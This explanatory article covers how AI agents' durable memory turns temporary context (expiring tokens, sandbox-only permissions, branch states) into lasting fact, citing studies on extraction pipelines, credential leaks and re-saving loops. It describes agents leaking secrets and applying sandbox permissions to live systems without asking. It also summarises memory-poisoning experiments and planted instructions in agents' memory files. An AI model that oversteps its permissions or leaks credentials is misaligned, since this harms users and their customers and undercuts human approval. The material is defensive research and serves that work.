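# Temporary context stored as permanent fact in AI agent memory

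## What an agent's memory is and what counts as temporary

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks. It reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. Many agents now keep notes between jobs so that people don't have to explain the same project each time. Sometimes a note records something that applied only for an afternoon, such as a password for a test server or permission to skip a safety check, and days later the agent treats it as a permanent fact. Memory pollution is the build-up of such entries, which can mislead the agent or reveal sensitive information, and it can happen through ordinary use, without an attacker.

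Suppose a developer is using a coding agent to find a bug in a billing service. The developer pastes in TOKEN-A, a string of characters that gives access to the staging server (a test copy of the live system) until midnight. The agent has a standing rule to ask before it changes anything on a server, but the developer tells it to skip the confirmations because this is a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. The developer also mentions that the service keeps its configuration in the operations team's repository, separate from the code. Only the configuration's location is worth remembering permanently, because the token expires at midnight and the permission to skip confirmations ends when the agent leaves the sandbox.

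### The context window and the session

The model inside an agent works from its context window, the text the surrounding software supplies at each step. In the cycle that *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes, the software fills the window with instructions and earlier material, and the model generates text. When that text contains a tool call, the software intercepts the call, runs the command and appends the output to the window. The model then continues. Everything in the billing example enters the window this way. TOKEN-A may enter twice, once when the developer pastes it and again when a failing command prints it in an error message.

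A session is one continuous run of this cycle, and the software clears the window when the session ends. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) makes the usual distinction between short-term memory, which ends with the session, and whatever persists across sessions. A bigger window helps the model recall things within a session, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, but its contents do not automatically carry over to the next one.

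Clearing the context window is crude, but it removes all temporary context. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found five agents with no memory across sessions, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. Such an agent cannot misuse TOKEN-A next week, but it also loses the configuration, so the developer has to explain it again.

### Durable memory

Durable memory is anything the agent or its software saves that a later session can load. The simplest form is a text file. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes two kinds. People write CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for a project, and the model writes "auto memory" from corrections and preferences that come up during work. At the start of each session, the software loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, and the model opens more detailed files when it needs them.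 *Inside the Scaffold* counts only agent-written notes as persistent memory, since the agent never updates the instructions people write for it.

Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period, but memory files stay until the user or the model edits or deletes them. A note reading "skip confirmations" can therefore remain after the transcript in which the developer gave the reason has been deleted.

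Other systems keep many short entries in a database and fetch a few at a time. The software turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a new task arrives, the software turns its wording into an embedding too, finds the closest entries and copies them into the window. This matching doesn't account for whether an entry is still true, so a request to deploy to staging will match an entry about TOKEN-A just as well after midnight as before. Retrieval is also uneven, so a bad entry can go unread for a dozen tasks and then turn up in the next. Zhang and colleagues gave several such systems groups of related coding tasks. The best of them, MemOS, retrieved 79% of the shared memory in every related task's first lookup, while Mem0 retrieved 58%.

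The third form contains no sentences at all. In *δ-mem* (2026), Lei, Zhang and colleagues attach a small matrix of numbers, eight by eight, to a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. As text arrives, the software computes from it a key vector $k_t$ (roughly, what the text is about) and a value vector $v_t$ (what to remember about it), and updates the matrix $S$:

$$S_t = \lambda_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

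The product $S_{t-1}k_t$ is what the matrix already returns for that key. The update writes only the difference between this and the new value, with $\beta_t$ setting how strongly to write and $\lambda_t$ how much of the old matrix to keep. To read the memory, the software multiplies the matrix by a query vector and uses the result, which isn't text, to adjust the model's attention, the computation that weighs the parts of its input against each other. A matrix kept for a later session is durable memory like any file, but nobody can open it and delete a line. Lei and colleagues warn that a single matrix has to hold facts, preferences, task progress and local events together, which makes them more likely to overwrite one another.

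All three forms have a write path and a read path. The write path runs from something that happens in a session to a saved entry, and includes choosing what to save, rewording it and merging it with what is already there. According to Lin and colleagues, it usually starts with an explicit request from the user, a summary of the dialogue, an observation of the environment, or material from another agent. The read path runs from the saved entry back to the model. AI Engineer's *Agent Memory*, a practitioners' guide, stresses that the two are separate, because the model can't see a saved entry until the application retrieves it and puts it in the input. So pollution changes what an agent does only if the polluted entry is both saved and retrieved. A saved secret is a partial exception, since anyone who can open the file can read it even if the agent never does.

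### The kinds of temporary context

Temporary context is information, a credential or an instruction that someone intends to apply only for a limited time, task or environment. One of these limits can apply without the others. TOKEN-A is limited by time, so a system can enforce its limit with a clock. The permission to skip confirmations has no expiry date but is limited to the sandbox, so it may still be sound there tomorrow even though it is already wrong on the live system today.

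Many credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that open a system) carry an expiry date, but that date may not match how long the credential is needed. For example, a developer may issue a key for one afternoon's debugging that works for a year. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, describes tokens that still work after the consent behind them has ended. The survey found that researchers usually treat credentials as configuration, and almost never as something with a beginning and an end that the agent's software must track.

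One-off instructions are harder to recognise because people phrase them the same way as lasting ones. In AI Engineer's example, a user who asks for bullet points in one report does not necessarily want them everywhere. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of current designs, describes a similar case in which a user picks Python for a single prototype and is then recorded as always preferring it. Elaine Rich's book-recommending program GRUNDY already made this distinction in 1979. It stored what it learned in the current dialogue separately from its lasting model of the reader, so that a current request could take precedence without erasing the general preference.

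Permissions for a sandbox are one-off instructions with more at stake. *LifeFuse-Mem* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the case in the billing example to introduce temporary overwrite, in which a temporary value replaces a lasting one and a later question gets the temporary answer. Here the agent loses its rule about asking first, so it stops asking, and the developer sees no error message.

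An agent can also store the temporary state of a branch or a server as lasting fact. A branch is a parallel copy of a project's code in which someone tries out changes. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) gives the example of a logging convention that an agent sees in one branch and that the team later changes or never merges into the main code. GitHub's documentation acknowledges that Copilot can save facts from proposed changes that developers closed without merging. Google's *Manage context and memory*, a guide to its Gemini CLI agent, shows a user asking the agent to save the staging server's address, 10.0.0.5, and the agent later writing that address into a deployment script. The guide presents this as telling the agent something once and having it "remember forever", but the saved address is useful only until the server's address changes, and the agent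 can't tell from the note when that will be. For details that change quickly, AI Engineer suggests saving a pointer to the authoritative source, with a dated copy of the value only if the agent needs one.

Information that is correct in one context can be worse than no information when an agent uses it in another. Zhang and colleagues tested this with library documentation rather than an agent's own notes, but the mismatch is of the same kind. On tasks using the Torch library, agents passed 75.6% with documentation for the right version, 71.1% with no documentation, and 37.8% with documentation for other versions.

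Temporary context also includes unfinished work, such as a half-applied fix, a guess about the cause of a bug, or a count of how many times the agent has retried a step. AAIF proposes asking whether the information exists so that the current run can resume or because it should influence future work. A pending approval, for example, matters only while its run is incomplete. OpenAI's Codex agent waits until a conversation has been idle for some time before summarising it, to avoid recording work still in progress, according to the feature's documentation, *Memories*. But idleness is only a rough sign of completion, because a developer who goes home with a bug half fixed also leaves the conversation idle.

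### Three faults that look similar

A wrong entry in an agent's memory need not have started as temporary context, and the origin affects which remedy can work.

Some lasting facts eventually change. If the operations team moves the configuration to a new repository in March, a note that was correct in December becomes stale. Nobody could have given the note an expiry date in advance, so the remedy has to involve noticing the change, which models do unreliably. AAIF cites STALE, a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which later evidence undermines an earlier memory without directly contradicting it. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 55.2% accuracy. Handling TOKEN-A doesn't require noticing a later change, because the developer gave the time limit along with the token. Everything needed to handle it properly was in the context window when the agent wrote the memory. The branch convention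 falls between the two, since a branch is provisional from the start but nobody knows yet whether the team will merge it.

Other entries were never true. AI Engineer relates a case in which a user had discussed Thailand and Turkey as alternative destinations, and the memory system recorded visits to both in the user's profile. Only the Thailand trip took place. TOKEN-A, by contrast, did open the staging server. The distinction between entries that were once true and entries that never were is less clear for instructions. If a summary drops the words "because this is a sandbox", it records a general rule that the developer never gave. Uncertainty can be lost in a similar way. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment, PASB, in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a fresh one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the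 user had, and editing the notes reduced the agent's reliance on the claim.

Finally, an attacker can plant a false or harmful memory, which researchers call memory poisoning. A doctored web page that the agent reads during normal work may be enough. Poisoning and accidental pollution share a write path, so we can learn something about one from experiments on the other, chiefly how readily an agent saves whatever passes through its context window. Attack success rates don't apply to accidents, because an attacker words the text so that the agent will save it and later retrieve it, while a developer who is debugging does not. Security researchers have studied accidents less than attacks. Of the twelve earlier surveys that Lin and colleagues compared with their own, three explicitly covered risks without an attacker, such as unintended disclosure or gradual drift in behaviour.

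### The next morning

When the developer opens a new session the following day, a correct memory would hold one new entry, along these lines:

```
Billing service: configuration is in the operations team's repository,
not with the code.
Source: the developer, while debugging staging, 3 December.
```

The entry includes its scope (the billing service) and its provenance (who supplied the fact and when), so that a person or a later session can check it. Claude Code is also supposed to save entries like this. Anthropic lists pointers to information outside the project as one of the four kinds of note the model keeps, and has the model skip anything it can work out from the code.

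The standing rule about confirmations would be the same as before the debugging began. TOKEN-A would appear nowhere, and an agent that needed the staging server again would ask for a new token. The agent could also reasonably keep a dated record that it debugged staging on 3 December with confirmations off. AI Engineer distinguishes this kind of episode from a reusable claim, and the record is harmless as history as long as no later session treats it as an instruction.

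Engineers and researchers disagree about where to put the safeguard that would achieve this. Some would filter information before the agent stores it. Others would store broadly and check each entry before use, attach a lifetime and a scope to every memory, or keep secrets and permissions out of memory altogether.

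## How temporary input gets written into lasting memory

In the billing example, the developer never decides that TOKEN-A or the permission to skip confirmations should outlast the afternoon. Both can still end up in durable memory, because an agent has several ways of saving things, and most of them involve a model shortening the record of what happened. The user may ask the agent to remember something, the software may extract facts after every exchange, or a model may summarise a long session. An agent can also save a script that contains a temporary value, or something it read during a background run that the user never saw.

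### Direct requests

When a developer says "remember the staging token", the agent correctly saves it, but the developer may only have meant to avoid pasting it again that day. A plain notes file has no field for an end date, so the time limit is recorded only if the agent writes it into the text. The Gemini CLI user who asked the agent to save the staging server's address had the same problem.

Broader requests are harder to follow well. Suppose the developer ends the session by asking the agent to save everything important. TOKEN-A was important all afternoon because nothing on staging worked without it, and it probably appears in the context window more often than the configuration's location, which came up once. The agent has to decide what to save mostly by how much it mattered during the session, which is a poor guide to whether it will matter next week.

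### Extraction after each exchange

Many systems don't wait for a request. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe the original design of a widely used memory system that looks for new facts after every exchange (Codex, by contrast, waits until a conversation has gone idle). The software gives a language model the newest pair of messages, usually one from the user and one from the assistant, along with a running summary of the conversation and about ten earlier messages:

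$$\phi(S,\ \text{recent messages},\ m_{t-1},\ m_t) = \{\omega_1, \dots, \omega_n\}$$

Here $S$ is the summary, $m_{t-1}$ and $m_t$ are the new messages, and each $\omega$ is a candidate fact, a short statement the model selects as worth keeping.

The software then finds the ten stored memories whose embeddings are closest to each candidate and passes them to the model, which picks one of four operations. ADD creates an entry when the store has nothing equivalent, UPDATE adds detail to an existing entry, DELETE removes an entry that the new information contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing. Chhikara and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for all of this, with no separate classifier to choose the operation.

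Suppose the store already holds the rule "Ask before changing anything on a server". The billing session could then go through the pipeline like this:

| What the developer says | Candidate fact | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use TOKEN-A for staging, it works until midnight" | "The staging token is TOKEN-A" | ADD | A new entry with no end date |
| "Skip the confirmations, this is a sandbox" | "The user wants confirmations skipped" | DELETE or UPDATE | The standing rule disappears or changes |
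| "The configuration is in the operations team's repository" | The same, in the third person | ADD | A correct entry |

A good model might keep the qualifiers or leave the token out, but the design doesn't require it to. The permission row is more worrying. Once the model has shortened the permission, the candidate contradicts a stored rule, and a contradiction is the condition for DELETE. That works when a user moves house, because the new address replaces the old one. But without the words that mark it as an exception, an exception to a rule looks like a change of mind, and the result is temporary overwrite.

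None of the four operations can record that a fact holds only until midnight or only in a sandbox, so the wording of the fact has to include that limit. A later update is also unlikely to reverse the change, because the pipeline runs when new messages arrive, and developers don't usually send one to say that they have left the sandbox and the old rule applies again.

Overwriting also makes the mistake hard to detect later. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of what memory systems record about their own entries, tested Mem0 version 1.0.5 and found that 12.7% of 10,074 entries showed a date of last update but no other trace of having changed. The test used Mem0's search and listing functions but not its history function, so the old text may have been recoverable. An agent that relied on search would still see only the new instruction and a date. Mem0's graph-based variant marks an outdated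 relationship as invalid instead of removing it, so an investigator could still find the old rule, but it would no longer apply. According to Commonplace, another memory project that compares itself with Mem0, Mem0's open-source code had dropped the four-way choice by May 2026 and only added entries.

### How the qualifier disappears

In both bad rows above, the model kept the main content and dropped the words that limited it. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, lists this error in its grading instructions as a "one-off requirement". That category would also cover the Python prototype that became a lasting preference. Under these instructions, the grader judges scope separately from meaning, because a memory can match the user's topic and still be too broad.

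Sometimes the verb form is the only sign that a fact is temporary. "I am using TOKEN-A for staging" suggests a temporary arrangement, and that suggestion is lost if the memory note reads "The developer uses TOKEN-A for staging". In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements that differed only in verb form, such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida", and had three models turn each statement into a memory note. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model rewrote the "am working" version as a standing fact and kept the form of the other, while the reverse never happened. The loss was less common in statements from existing conversation datasets than in these invented ones, with each model making the change in 5 to 9 of 27 to 29 cases.

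Stating a time limit explicitly doesn't reliably preserve it. Panthi and colleagues also ran a later version of Mem0 with DeepSeek V4 Flash writing the notes, and it dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes and "at the moment" from 104. Usually only a date remained, so a later reader could see how old the fact was but not that the user had presented it as temporary. With Gemini 3 Flash writing the notes from the same inputs, the losses fell to 22 and 1. Changing only the model can therefore change what a memory system forgets. Panthi and colleagues didn't test "for this session", but it is closer to "for now" than to a date.

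A limit such as "until midnight" is more likely to survive if the writer converts it to an actual date. Explicit end dates survived in all three memory systems the researchers tested. When models read those notes months later, knew the current date and could answer "unknown", they almost always declined to treat the facts as current. In a different task without that option, models used 59 or 60 of 60 facts whose stated end month had passed. Keeping the date is therefore necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it.

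The practical effect of losing the verb form is less clear. When Panthi and colleagues let models either act on a remembered fact or check it with the user, GLM-5.2 acted without asking on 64% of "works" notes and 40% of "is working" notes. Kimi K2.6 did so less often on "works" notes (58%) than on "is working" notes (66%), and for some models the verb form made no difference.

Telling the model that writes the note to preserve tense had mixed results. Two models stopped losing tense entirely, but OLMo-2-32B's loss rate rose from 59% to 100%. Giving the note a separate field for the user's own words worked better. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost the tense of 99 of 120 statements when it wrote free text, but kept the original wording in all 120 structured records.

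The writer can also lose track of who said something, which matters for permissions. Suppose the agent, not the developer, had suggested turning confirmations off for good, and the developer never replied. A memory reading "Confirmations are off for billing deployments" would record that suggestion as a decision. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a claim directly, and in the other it came only from a tool, a third party or the assistant. The study ran seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from real systems, on seven models.

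In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave an unapproved claim more authority than its source allowed. The remaining combination stored none of the unapproved claims. On average, the models writing the notes left out 74% of these claims, upgraded 17.8% by giving them too much authority, and kept 8.2% with the source's limits intact. About two-thirds of the claims that reached memory had therefore been upgraded. When Zhan and colleagues forced the models to keep the claim, upgrades rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement reduced that to 9.9%, so the models can evidently record who said what, though they mostly didn't without being told to.

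### Summaries of long sessions

Content is shortened again when a session outgrows the context window. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. As the window fills, the software replaces older messages with a summary so that the session can continue. Under some settings, a model first reviews the session and chooses what to save in the agent's long-term memory files.

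In a session long enough to be summarized more than once, an early summary can drop the reason for an instruction. The developer might ask to turn confirmations off "because this is a sandbox", and the first summary might shorten this to "confirmations off, as the developer asked". Whatever writes the final notes then works from that summary, so even a careful model with good instructions can't restore the missing reason.

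Summaries seem to lose information about time more readily than other details, at least when the prompt doesn't ask for it. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) tested a method that compresses long conversations to their gist, using a prompt that told the model to keep facts, relationships, decisions and plans. Only 3% of the information about time survived, because dates weren't on the list of things to keep. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised that to 62%, and accuracy on questions about time rose by 31 percentage points with little loss of accuracy on other questions. The test covered when events happened, not how long a permission lasted, so a prompt that preserves dates could still lose a qualifier such as "because this is a sandbox".

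Notes written at the end of a session may also have a problem because the model writes them when its context is most crowded. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026), a field report from a small calligraphy business that runs about a dozen specialised agents, presents this as a working theory. It describes sessions that routinely pass 300,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) before they close. The report also gives the obvious objection that the same model is the only one that has seen the whole session.

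### Scripts and workflow notes

Coding agents also save procedures. Once the billing service is running on staging, the agent might keep the command that worked:

```
billing-deploy --target staging --token TOKEN-A --yes
```

This line contains both pieces of temporary context. The token is easy to spot, but the permission to skip confirmations appears only as the flag `--yes`. A model unlikely to record "the user never wants confirmations" might still save this command, because it looks like a technical detail and it worked. Discarding the whole line would also lose the name of the tool and the target, which the next session will need.

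*MUSE* (2026), a memory system for scientific coding agents, has a model audit its saved lessons for faults of this sort. The prompt lists "accidental universal claims", "invented permissions" and repairs recorded as successful that nobody tested. The model can check a disputed lesson against the original task records. This helps because a saved command ending in `--yes` doesn't show that the developer once attached a condition to it. The list shows which errors the designers were worried about, but not how often they occur.

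### The re-saving loop

An agent can also save memories it already has a second time. According to Mem0's documentation, its OpenClaw plugin inserts relevant memories into the context before each turn and also extracts lasting facts from the conversation. If the extracting model can't distinguish an inserted memory from something the user has just said, it will treat the memory as new information.

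Skysphere Labs, which builds a memory add-on for OpenClaw, found the user's name stored 14 times in its own database and his time zone 7 times, each copy with a different timestamp. The add-on had been putting a block of remembered facts into every response, and its extraction step had been reading the block as user input. The developers fixed this by discarding any message that contained the block's markers. The filter should stop direct copying, but it would miss a memory that the agent repeats in its own words, because the repeated version has no markers.

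When software saves a temporary instruction again each time the agent recalls it, the new timestamps do more damage than the duplicate entries. Suppose a developer tells the agent to "skip confirmations" on Monday. If the agent recalls this on Thursday and the software saves it again, Monday's permission now has an entry dated Thursday. A rule that deletes or distrusts old entries would not affect the new copy. Several copies with different dates can also look like something the user has said repeatedly.

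The largest public example, described in *mem0-vigil-recall* (jamebobob, 2026), is an audit of all 10,134 entries that a modified copy of Mem0 stored for one personal agent over 32 days, from 23 February to 26 March 2026. jamebobob judged 97.8% of them junk, which leaves about 220 worth having. A small local model, gemma2:2b, extracted the entries for the first 20 days, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted them for the last 12.

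The developer of Jamgate, a filter for agent memory, discusses the audit in project documentation published on Socket. The junk included duplicates, trivia, passing remarks and "dead states", or conditions that no longer held. Dead states are the closest match to temporary context stored as fact, so the 97.8% includes much besides the problem discussed here. In the most striking case, 808 entries, or 8% of the store, recorded that the user preferred the text editor Vim, which nobody in that system used. The extraction model had produced this false preference once, the software had stored it, and later sessions recalled it and extracted it again. In Mem0's published design, the comparison with similar memories should have caught the repeats and resulted in NOOP.

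In the batch that the stronger model extracted, 89.6% of entries were still junk, although the useful share rose from about 2% to about 10%, which is a real improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the two models processed different days, and Sonnet 4.6 took over a store already full of bad entries, which recall could keep feeding back to it. The audit also covers a single deployment, and the person who ran the system judged the entries. Jamgate's developer used to quote the 97.8% figure prominently but has stopped, partly for these reasons. The developer now argues that the loop will continue with any extraction model unless there is a check between extraction and storage. Skysphere's experience fits that argument fairly well, since a simple check for markers fixed its loop.

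jamebobob gave up on Mem0 and moved to a setup without the extraction step. Mem0 later closed the issue in which jamebobob had published the full breakdown, and a maintainer described changes released in April 2026 that target these problems.

### Background runs

The remaining route doesn't need the user to be present. OpenClaw's heartbeat feature wakes the agent at intervals to check email, messages or news feeds. By default, it runs in the same session as the user's conversation. If the agent decides nothing needs attention, the software hides its reply, but whatever the agent read can stay in the context. For example, the agent might read at noon that the staging server is down until three o'clock. If the developer later asks it to save what it learned that day, it could save "staging is down", even though the developer may never have seen the message.

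Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured this route using false information. They built a private copy of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and planted posts that recommended software versions with known security flaws, risky financial products or academic papers that don't exist. Each post came from a moderator's account and had comments agreeing with it. Five OpenClaw agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5 but with different personalities, read the posts during background runs. After some unrelated tasks, the researchers either sent the agent a user message asking it to save its memory, worded at one of four strengths, or made no such request. They then started a fresh session and gave the agent a task to which the false information was relevant, without mentioning the site.

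In one version of the experiment, the background run sent the agent straight to the planted post. In another, the agent browsed a feed in which one post in twenty was false. The shares below are averages over the three topics, and the shares for fresh sessions come from agents without web search.

| Request to save | Saved, single post | Misled a fresh session | Saved, one post in twenty | Misled a fresh session |
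|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint to note anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request to save what it learned | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request to review the whole session and save useful findings | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

None of the requests referred to the planted post. A conscientious user might make any of them at the end of the day, and the more thorough the request, the more false information the agents generally saved. The dip from 17.8% to 13.3% in the one-in-twenty column is probably noise, because each row covers only 45 runs (five agents in nine scenarios) and the difference is eight runs versus six. Agents that saved nothing were never misled in the fresh session, which suggests that the effect passed through the memory files.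 Web search helped only partly. With the strongest request, it cut the share of misled sessions from 75.6% to 42.2% in the single-post version.

As with other attacks, these rates don't measure how often an agent would save TOKEN-A by accident. The researchers surrounded the posts with agreement because an earlier part of the study had found that agreement persuaded the agents most. An expiring token or a maintenance notice has no such agreement around it, though it has the advantage of being true when the agent reads it. The sharp fall in the one-in-twenty version also suggests that an isolated remark among a day's many messages is much less likely to reach memory than the 91% rate implies.

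The experiment used a single model and the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. In February a developer proposed a fix that removes uneventful background runs from the session's transcript. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that background runs would still share a session with the user's conversation, so an agent asked to save the day's work would still choose from a mix of what the user told it and what it happened to read.

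## What harm it does, and how often

Most polluted entries probably do nothing, because the agent never retrieves them or has no reason to act on them. The others can expose a saved secret, lead the agent to act on an address or permission that no longer applies, or crowd out useful entries. Researchers have produced all three harms in tests. It is harder to tell how often they happen in ordinary use, because a scan of public code can count leaked secrets but usually can't show how each one got there.

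### Revealing a secret

Suppose the billing agent has saved TOKEN-A in notes that the whole team shares. A colleague without access to staging might ask what the agent knows about the billing service and get the token in the answer. The agent might also copy the token into a deployment script, or a developer might commit the notes file to the project's repository, where anyone with read access can find the token. The damage depends on whether the token still works.

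*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues from the software company Workday, tested how readily an agent repeats a saved token. The researchers took 500 sets of past conversations and added sentences such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829" to the user's messages. The memory software stored those messages in full, as a list of key facts, or as one sentence per session. The researchers then questioned the agent without opening the stored text themselves. They asked directly for the token, asked what the agent remembered about the user, or imitated an attacker requesting a debugging dump. The imitated attacker's request never worked on GPT-4o-mini.

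The table shows the share of tokens that the questions recovered, averaged over settings in which the software fetched one, three or six entries. The Llama figures come from a smaller run with 100 sets of conversations.

| What the software stored | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full messages | 73% | 70% | 68% |
| Key facts | 29% | 28% | 24% |
| One sentence per session | 27% | 2% | 8% |

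When the software stored full messages, fetching more of them helped the agent answer correctly but also exposed the token more often. With Gemma, going from one entry to six raised the share of ordinary questions that the agent answered correctly from 46% to 66%, and the share of tokens recovered from 47% to about 90%. When the software stored key facts instead, the number of entries made no difference to leakage, because an entry without the token can't reveal it. Switching to key facts lowered the share of correct answers by only about five percentage points for Gemma and GPT-4o-mini.

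With full messages, the results for direct and indirect questions differed by 10 points on Gemma and 13 on GPT-4o-mini. With key facts, they differed by at most one point, so a colleague who innocently asks what the agent remembers is about as likely to see a token as someone who asks for it directly.

The shortening that strips the conditions from a permission also removes most tokens. But these tokens were random strings unrelated to the rest of the conversation, so there was little reason for a model to keep them. A summary of that afternoon would probably be more likely to include TOKEN-A, because it made the staging server work.

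An agent can also expose a credential that it never saved to memory. *Remembering More, Risking More*, by Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, describes a user who asks a coding agent to write a script that checks whether services are running. The agent saves only a note on how to carry out the check. When the user asks for the check again in a later session, the agent follows its note and exposes credentials from the configuration files.

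The researchers wrote 20 developer tasks and ran them on seven combinations of two agent platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, and four models. They used unique marker strings as credentials. The agent was allowed to read the files, but they counted an exposure if a marker appeared in its reply, in a file it wrote or in the log of its tool calls. Before each task, they filled the memory with up to 20,000 tokens (very roughly 15,000 words) of harmless notes about unrelated development work.

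With no extra notes, none of the seven combinations of model and platform exposed a credential. With the full 20,000 tokens of notes, each exposed one in 2 to 7 of the 20 tasks, or 10% to 35%. GPT-5.4 reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, so the platform mattered as well as the model. Two combinations exposed a credential in one fewer task with 20,000 tokens than with 10,000. No agent pointed out the problem.

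Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer two explanations. A long memory may dilute the agent's attention to safety instructions, and notes full of configuration files and environment variables may make handling credentials seem routine. The test can't distinguish between these because all the added notes were about development work. It also doesn't show that text from memory does more harm than the same amount of text from elsewhere. A password in an internal log counts the same as one in a reply, though fewer people may read the log. Still, this kind of fault is easy to miss in testing, because a developer who tried the saved health check on the first day would have seen nothing wrong.

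### Secrets in public code

The clearest large-scale evidence of temporary credentials in saved files comes from Claude Code's command approvals. Before Claude Code runs a new command, the developer can approve it and choose not to be asked again. The software then saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of a quick look at a staging database, which leaves the database password in the file as part of a permanent approval.

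In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported searching public GitHub repositories for these files. It found 104,185 copies, 1,122 of which contained a total of 1,379 secrets, according to a Japanese news report, IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports another 1,160 secrets from repositories' history, shared settings files and saved agent transcripts. Secrets build up as a file grows. Apiiro found a real secret in a tenth of the files larger than 8 kilobytes, but in fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes.

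Apiiro didn't try the credentials, so we don't know how many still worked. It reproduced the behaviour with recent models, and Cornelißen concludes that the cause is how Claude Code stores approvals, not the model. IT Post reports that the head of Claude Code has since said Anthropic is considering removing secrets from the saved commands.

The same file also ends up in published software. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a scan of about 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The file was in 428 of them, and 33 copies contained credentials. Some were only logins for local test accounts, but others were tokens for publishing packages or controlling GitHub accounts. Withdrawing a package doesn't help much, because the registry keeps the published version. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries*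 (2026) reports that secret scanners often miss the file because they look for familiar patterns in source code, and these credentials sit inside commands in a tool's local settings.

These files are durable memory in the broad sense, because later sessions load them. But the software copies each command word for word, and no model decides what to keep, so these figures don't show how often a model would write TOKEN-A into its notes. The developer also meant the approval to last, even if the password was only for that afternoon.

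Keys also turn up in instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. Radware's *The New .env* reproduces a troubleshooting note that the security company saw repeatedly, titled 'Fixing the "API key invalid" error'. Someone would naturally write such a note after debugging, but the example doesn't show whether a developer or an agent wrote it.

The totals for all leaked secrets are much larger and even less specific. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets exposed on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Code changes made with AI assistance leaked secrets at about twice the rate of changes by people alone. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them valid, in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard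 way of connecting agents to outside tools. None of these figures shows how many leaks memory caused. A developer may have typed the key into the file by hand, and people who rely on AI assistance may differ from other developers in ways that affect how often they leak secrets.

### Acting on an old address or permission

An expired token usually causes the mildest failure. The server rejects TOKEN-A, the agent reports an error, and the developer supplies a new token. An old address can fail without producing an error. Suppose the agent saved 10.0.0.5 as the billing server's address but didn't record that it was the staging copy. Months later, the developer asks for a script that sends customers' invoices from the live service, and the agent uses the saved address. If the staging server still responds, the script appears to work while real customer data goes to a machine that may be less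 secure.

An agent can also apply a permission meant for a sandbox to a live system. Its memory might contain a note that the developer wants no confirmations, or a saved command ending in `--yes`. When the developer later asks it to deploy to the live system, it could delete a column from the customer database without asking. Software outside the model can prevent this by requiring approval regardless of the agent's notes, so the danger is greatest where the agent's own rule about asking is the only safeguard.

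Agents sometimes follow instructions they find in their memory files. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, planted malicious instructions in the files of Claude Code and Codex. These could steer later sessions, though success varied substantially with the model and the attacker's goal. The closest evidence on accidental misuse comes from the other half of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' study, which tested office assistants. It used about 4,000 generated messages each for a medical practice and a university registrar, along with real mailboxes from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

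In one case, someone corrected a postal code in an email thread and asked the assistant to confirm the address, and the assistant replied with the old code from memory. In another, a student asked whether everything was in order for graduation in May. The assistant had a stored approval that applied only to December 2023, but it told the student that everything appeared to be in order and that official confirmation would arrive within two business days.

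Such errors are hard to measure over time. On the Enron mailboxes, even an assistant without memory produced more unsafe replies per month as the crisis deepened, because it had more email to answer and the subjects were more sensitive. The researchers therefore replayed part of a message history, froze the memory and asked the same 40 questions at each stage, once with memory and once without. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the answer without memory was safe and they could trace the unsafe part to a stored entry.

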